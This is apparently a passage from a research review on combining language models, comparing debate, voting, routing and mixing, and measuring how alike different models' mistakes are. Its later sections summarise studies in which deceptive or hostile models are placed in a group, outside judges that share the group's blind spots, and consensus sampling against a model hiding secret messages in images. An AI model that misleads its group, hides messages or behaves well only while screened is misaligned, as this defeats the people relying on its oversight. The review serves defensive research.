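Lotfi and colleagues add some evidence on how to average predictions. Averaging probabilities consistently beat averaging logits in their tests.

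### Comparisons at equal cost

*MoCo* does partly control for the number of model calls in one experiment. Feng and colleagues filled eight slots with one, two, four or eight different models, repeating each model equally often. Scores rose consistently with the number of different models. There were always eight slots, so extra calls cannot explain the trend. However, the paper does not identify the model that filled all eight slots. If it was not the strongest, adding other models also raised the average quality of the pool. Li and colleagues found this problem in an earlier test of mixing, where repeating the best model reversed the result.

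*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, using stricter controls. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
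| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the tests but did not clearly beat the vote on any. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the models took each other's answers as input.

Ferreira and colleagues then formed 80 teams of three different models. A vote over nine answers from each team averaged 89.4%, and a debate among the same models averaged 88.4%. In 19 combinations of team and task, a debate among weak or middling models beat the best member's single answer by at least 10 points. There, debate gained 13.5 points on average and voting gained 16.4. Part of the teams' gain probably came from the extra sampling, since the best member answered only once, and taking nine answers instead of one from a single model raised the average MMLU score by 6.9 points.

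The strength of the members mattered much more than their variety. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7%, teams of three middling ones 87.0% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. Once the researchers controlled for strength, teams drawn from more model families did no better.

Small technical choices can distort these comparisons. In the first runs of the single-model tests, debate trailed a matched vote by 1.84 points. Some debates had filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, leaving no room for a final answer. With a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

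The conclusion is much the same when methods are given equal token budgets instead of equal numbers of answers. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), the difference between debate and repeated sampling ranged from 0.4 points in favour of sampling to 0.7 in favour of debate, all within the margin of error. Both did better than one long chain of reasoning. For Falcon3 7B on GSM8K, debate scored 91.4% and the single long chain 81.5%.

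In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the model Ministral scored 70.0% on difficult MMLU questions when a prompt told it to work carefully and check its answer, but only 62.0% after a debate that used about 19 times as many tokens. But on a hard version of GSM8K, the same prompt lowered its score from 24.7% to 18.7%. An operator would have to test longer reasoning on the task before relying on it as a lower-compute substitute for a group.

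Combining different models can also beat sampling the best one repeatedly. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Averaging the predictions of the three most accurate models scored 74.8%, while a vote over three samples from the best model scored 71.9%. Three models chosen at random scored 70.0%. The set-up may favour mixing, because the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so one model's samples probably varied little. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) also reports that a multi-round procedure did better with a mixed group than with the group's best member alone.

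### How similar the models' mistakes are

Repeated sampling is hard to beat partly because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

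Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A developer who picks the strongest model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right. The measure is

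(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. By this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

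Similarity also weakens any method in which one model judges another. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate. A ranker or aggregator could make the same error when it chooses among a group's answers.

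The problem extends beyond multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme cases. If the errors were independent, averaging 15 estimates should shrink the error by a factor of about 3.9, but in one test averaging did not shrink the models' shared bias at all.

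The evidence on open-ended writing is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. About 80% of the replies mentioned a river, but the rest included many other comparisons, and time was one of the least varied of 12 topics. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 20% to 32% of replies with different ideas still passed the original paper's similarity threshold, because they answered the same prompt in a similar form. Some excess similarity remained, but without comparable human replies, nobody can say whether the models are unusually uniform.

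In the general-purpose pool, two other routers beat the best of the three models by more than 6 points, so the models must have differed enough for a good choice among them to help. Feng and colleagues are therefore probably wrong to suspect that similar answers held back their trained router, which chose among the same three models.

### Tests with stronger models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested up to 67 models in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have overtaken these, but most studies of collaboration used far weaker ones.

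Chen's analysis starts from β (beta), the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. A perfect router would score 1 − β, and the same limit applies to votes and cascades, which also return one of the members' answers. The most any of them can gain over the best single model is

(share of questions the best model gets wrong) − β.

| | Mathematics | Programming contests | Science, multiple choice |
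|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the pool | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| Every model wrong | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Largest possible gain | 11.2 points | 9.6 points | 15.4 points |

A method that writes a new answer, such as LLM-Blender, can in principle exceed this limit.

Developers often judge a pool by the correlation between each pair of models' errors, but Chen shows that these pairwise correlations do not determine β. For example, two pools of three models could make the following mistakes on four questions.

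| Question | Models that are wrong in pool A | Models that are wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both pools, every model gets two questions wrong, and every pair of models fails together on exactly one. A perfect router would still score 100% with pool A and 75% with pool B, while majority voting would score 25% with pool A and 75% with pool B. A pool that is better for perfect routing can therefore be worse for voting.

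The possible gains were very hard to obtain. On a mix of easier tests, a simple trained router choosing among 15 models scored 90.6%, while the best single model scored 90.1%. Two more elaborate routers did worse than the best model. Another router gave GPT-5 mini a summary of each model's strengths and had it pick one, and it picked the best overall model every time.

Chen also tried majority voting with all 455 possible groups of three models. On average, the vote scored 2 points below the group's best member on the easier tests and 10 points below it on MMLU-Pro, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

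Mixing worked better among models of similar quality. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared groups of three models with three samples from the best model. The mixed groups were more accurate by an average of 2.7 points. The errors of models in a mixed group had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated samples from one model. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage fell to 2.0 points and was not statistically significant.

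Multiple-choice questions can make a pool look more capable than it is, because one of its models may guess correctly. Chen put 79 of the science questions to the models again without the answer options. Every model failed on 10 of them, though at least one had answered each of those 10 correctly in multiple-choice form. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the group collectively knew the answers. But if each question has four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. A majority vote among the 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

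*RE-PRESENT* (2026) tries to recover more of the possible gain by asking the models disputed questions again in a different form. This worked better than combining a single round of answers, which suggests that one round often contains too little information to tell which model is right.

### Choosing the team

A developer can measure β before building anything by running the candidate models on a sample of graded questions. In Chen's mathematics test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 questions. Allowing for sampling error, β is at least about 3%, so no router, vote or cascade could score above about 97% with that pool. If the best model is already close to the limit, collaboration cannot improve the score enough to justify the added expense.

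If there is room for improvement, the simplest policy is to take the most accurate models. Teng and colleagues tried to improve on it by also rewarding teams whose members fail on different questions and spread their probabilities differently over the options. For the first of these they used a statistic called Yule's Q,

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc),

where a and d count the questions that both models get right and both get wrong, and b and c count those that only one of them gets right. If two models are both right on 60 questions, both wrong on 20 and split on the other 20, with 10 each, Q is (1,200 − 100) / (1,200 + 100) = 0.85. Independent errors would give 0.

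When a trained component combined the predictions, this selection rule scored 75.5%, compared with 74.7% for picking the three most accurate models. The rule chose a different team on only three of the seven benchmarks, where it gained an average of 1.9 points. On six further benchmarks, its overall advantage was 0.3 points. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) selected teams by how much new information each model adds, and lowered the error rate on a version of MMLU from 15.0% to 14.4% with four models. Accuracy therefore matters most in choosing a team, and measures of variety are useful mainly for deciding between models of similar strength.

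These methods need graded questions from the intended task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, avoid this by comparing models' replies to unrelated prompts with a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed size of reply x, and xy is the two replies joined together, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

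Two replies that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. If they shared more patterns and compressed to 550 bytes together, the distance would be 0.3. The researchers then remove the part of the distance that the replies' length and mix of characters would explain.

Among 38 models, pairs that were further apart on this measure chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often on all ten benchmarks. Differences in the meaning of the replies had no such benefit once the researchers held this measure constant. In majority votes, teams of five chosen for variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable teams, but only slightly more correct ones. Much of the improvement came from not answering, since the vote returned no answer unless three models agreed, and this is useful where a person can take over the unanswered questions.

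Feng and colleagues tested two selection methods that need even less information. One prompts a language model to choose three of eight models from their written descriptions, and the other picks the three whose descriptions differ most. Both produced teams that beat randomly selected teams and the best single model.

Their results also show how much one member can matter. They held debates among four of five models, leaving out a different one each time. Average accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 72.9% to 87.2%, depending on which model they left out.

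## What one faulty or hostile model does to the group

Most of these comparisons assume that every model in a group tries to answer well. But when the models come from different developers, one may be badly trained, misinformed or built to cause harm. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one bad model joins five sound ones.

The sound models were versions of Qwen2.5 7B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of data. The researchers made four kinds of model meant to give wrong or unsafe answers and tested them with eight collaboration methods on ten datasets.

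### Results by method

The table shows the published scores averaged over all ten datasets. The third column gives the scores with whichever bad model did the most damage. In feedback, models comment on each other's answers before revising them. DARE-TIES merges models by discarding many of the changes each one learned in fine-tuning and combining the rest.

| Method | Five sound models | With the most damaging bad model | Relative change |
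|---|---|---|---|
| Graph router | 54.5% | 36.4% | −33% |
| Trained router | 60.7% | 49.3% | −19% |
| Logit contrast | 43.8% | 40.6% | −7% |
| Feedback | 46.3% | 43.0% | −7% |
| Debate | 57.8% | 54.2% | −6% |
| DARE-TIES | 61.1% | 58.2% | −5% |
| Greedy soup | 54.7% | 54.7% | 0% |
| Averaging logits | 48.7% | 50.0% | +3% |

Yang and colleagues report slightly different figures for the largest drops, but routing still does worst: about 35% for the graph router and 22% for the trained router, compared with 7% for feedback and 5% for debate.

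The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because only the routers, debate and feedback were tested with all four kinds of bad model, while the logit and weight methods were tested with two. On those two kinds, each router's largest drop is about 14%, still about twice that of any other method.

Small differences between methods probably mean little, because adding a bad model sometimes raised the score. One kind of bad model raised the average score for feedback by 11%. In another test, on GSM8K with models from several families, three kinds lowered the graph router's score from 56.9% to about 43%, but the fourth raised it to 79.1%.

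### Why routers are more exposed

A router can let the bad model write the whole reply, with no other model to correct it. In the main GSM8K test, the graph router's score fell from 73.8% to 26.0% when the group gained a model that scored 0% by itself. If the router's other choices were as accurate as before, it sent about 65% of the questions to the bad model. A router trained on that model's practice answers should have learned to avoid it, so the drop may be partly due to a poor router.

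Averaging limits each model's influence on the output. Suppose six equally weighted models choose between a right and a wrong token, and the five sound ones each give the right token a probability of 88%, a logit advantage of 2. If the system averages logits, the bad model can bring the two tokens level by giving the wrong token a logit advantage of 10, which is difficult but possible. It would have to give the right token a probability below 0.005%. If the system averages probabilities instead, the right token keeps a probability of 73% even if the bad model gives it zero.

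Logit contrast is less protected against a bad model because it favours one model's predictions over the others'. One bad model cut its GSM8K score from 56.5% to 22.0%. The greedy soup can leave the bad model out.

A method can be hard to corrupt and still perform poorly. With no bad model present, averaging logits scored 48.7%, while the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B model that all the members came from scored 57.5%. The trained router, with the bad model that hurt it most, did about as well as averaging did with no bad model.

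The same is true of safety. On CocoNot, debate among the five sound models scored 29.8%, compared with 56.8% for the trained router. The most damaging bad models lowered debate to 20.0% and the router to 36.8%, so the router with a bad model still scored higher than debate without one.

### Misleading members in a discussion

A model that isn't hostile can also mislead the others. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three debaters a false passage about the question. They compared the debate with a vote among three independent answers, one of them based on the same passage. Debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse.

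The misinformed model had more chances to change the other debaters' minds because it disagreed with them more often. In any one disagreement, they were no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. The group adopted the misinformed model's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Debate did help in most tests where two or all three members were misinformed, beating the vote by up to 24 points. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three had the false passage and the group decided by voting. The warning did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a verifier to list unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, perhaps because the debaters had already settled on their answers. Reviewers may do better in other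 settings. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding a reviewing agent and having agents challenge each other corrected up to 96.4% of faulty agents' errors.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one model made a decision after reading five others' opinions. Most models remained fairly accurate when one or two of those opinions were deliberately wrong, but their accuracy collapsed at three. With all five wrong, Gemma 3 12B scored below 10%. Misleading models did more harm when they were more capable or wrote longer arguments. In one setting, accuracy dropped by about 10 points when a single misleading model wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence.

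Even a model that is merely weak can lower the group's accuracy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) grouped two copies of Llama 3.1 8B with the weaker Mistral 7B. A vote on their initial MMLU answers scored 51.8%, but a vote after debate scored 43.6%. With two copies of the stronger GPT-4o-mini in place of Llama, debate lowered the score by only 2 points. *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar effect among small models acting as judges. When they disagreed at first, discussion led the correct one to abandon its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases.

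A plain majority vote is better at limiting the damage from a weak model. In one set of tasks in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), the weakest of three models failed 30 times out of 70, while a majority vote of the three failed once. The best model alone never failed, so the vote protected against the weakest model but did not clearly match the best one.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports a much more favourable result, in which groups of seven still performed well with six malicious members. But each task had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models did well on them and weak ones did not. That test is too narrow to outweigh the other studies.

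Mixture-of-Agents is vulnerable because its last model rewrites whatever it receives. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) used three models to answer, three to rewrite the answers and one to merge them. The group's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 49.2%, but it fell to 37.9% when one of the rewriting models was deceptive. The merging model alone scored 38.1%, so one deceptive model removed the whole benefit of using a group. A larger merging model did not reduce the damage on these open-ended questions.

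### Excluding a suspect

Wolf and colleagues' simplest successful defence converts the last three replies before the merge into embeddings, sorts them into two clusters and discards the smaller one. This restored the win rate to 50.2%. The method relies on sound models being in the majority and giving similar replies, so it would also discard a correct reply that differed from the rest.

Yang and colleagues tested two other approaches with routing, debate and feedback. In the first, the members of a debate or feedback group vote to exclude a model they suspect before they start. Routers instead sometimes use their second choice of model. In the second, an outside judge or reward model scores the members' initial answers and disables the lowest scorer.

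The paper's abstract reports that these defences restored performance to an average of 95.31% of its initial level. With no defence, the systems kept about 84% of their initial performance, so the defences recovered roughly 70% of what was lost to the bad models.

Outside supervision kept 96.8% of the original score, about 4.5 points more than the members' own efforts. Safety was harder to restore, with an average of 89.2% on CocoNot and a worst case of about 75%. Using the second choice of model could also make results worse. On HumanEval, a coding test, it lowered the compromised trained router's score from 83.6% to 72.1%.

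Some of the recovery may be unrelated to the bad model. Feedback among the five sound models scored 64.3% on HumanEval, but with a bad model present and a judge screening the members, it scored 87.9%, so the judge was probably removing weak members in general. A fairer baseline would be a group of sound models screened the same way.

Yang and colleagues tried no defences for logit or weight methods, and they tested defences for the other methods against only the two most damaging kinds of bad model. One was easy to spot, since it scored below 3% on eight of the ten datasets by itself. The other matched the ordinary Qwen model on GSM8K but scored only 4.0% on CocoNot, so a judge given only its mathematics answers would have had no reason to exclude it. They did not test a model built to behave well during screening, which would be even harder to catch.

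Excluding one suspect model is also not enough if several are bad. With five bad models in the pool, performance fell by 88.0% on CocoNot and 58.9% on GSM8K. Bad models that all behaved the same way did more damage than a varied set.

If members vote on whom to exclude, they should do so before any discussion. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how many independent voters three debaters are worth, using the formula

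n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their correctness. If they are right and wrong independently, ρ is 0 and n is 3. After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had initially divided them, n was between 1.02 and 1.07. For models that reconsidered their answers alone, it was between 1.70 and 2.10. Over three rounds, debate also raised the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with reconsidering alone. A unanimous vote against one member after a debate may therefore amount to little more than one opinion.

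### When the judge makes the same mistakes

An outside judge helps only if it can recognise the errors it is meant to catch. If the judge shares a misconception with four of the five members, it may give the fifth member's correct answer the lowest score, and the defence would then remove the only member that was right.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models to grade one another. Judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake, so they overrated weaker models, especially those from their own family. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves. The judge in *Among Us* was the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B model, from which all the members came. It worked well because the researchers had deliberately given the bad models faults that the judge did not have. The result does not show that the judge would catch mistakes common to the whole Qwen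 family.

Adding more judges may not solve the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a panel cannot correct errors that all its judges share, and even judges of different types may share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model. An operator therefore needs some questions with known answers, or human checks, to find the errors the judges miss.

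### Limiting a bad model without identifying it

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that does not have to work out which model is bad. They point out that choosing one of several models at random, with equal odds, leaves the system exposed to a single unsafe member. Their method returns a reply only if enough of the other models could plausibly have written it:

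1. A model picked at random writes a candidate reply.
2. All k models calculate the probability that they would have written it.
3. The system accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k, where s is the number of models assumed to be safe.
4. If the system rejects the reply, it tries again, and after R attempts it declines to answer.

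With three models and s = 2, a reply to which the models assign probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1% has a 1.5 / 2 = 75% chance of acceptance. A reply that one model gives 30% and the other two give 0.01% has only about a 0.1% chance. Kalai and colleagues proved that the risk of an unsafe reply is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

Consensus sampling was tested with three sources of images, one of which hid secret messages in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no pictures with hidden messages in 30 trials. It returned no picture at all in 37% of trials when allowed one attempt, but always returned one when allowed four. The test was deliberately simplified by having the bad source give its own pictures a probability of 100% and all others zero.

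The method is harder to apply to long text because even sound models may give each other's replies tiny probabilities. The system would then usually decline to answer. It also needs every model's probability for the complete reply, which rules out most closed models. If the same jailbreak works on most of the models, their agreement offers no protection. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking rejected replies, identifying models that appear unsafe for a task and excluding them from the group's decision.
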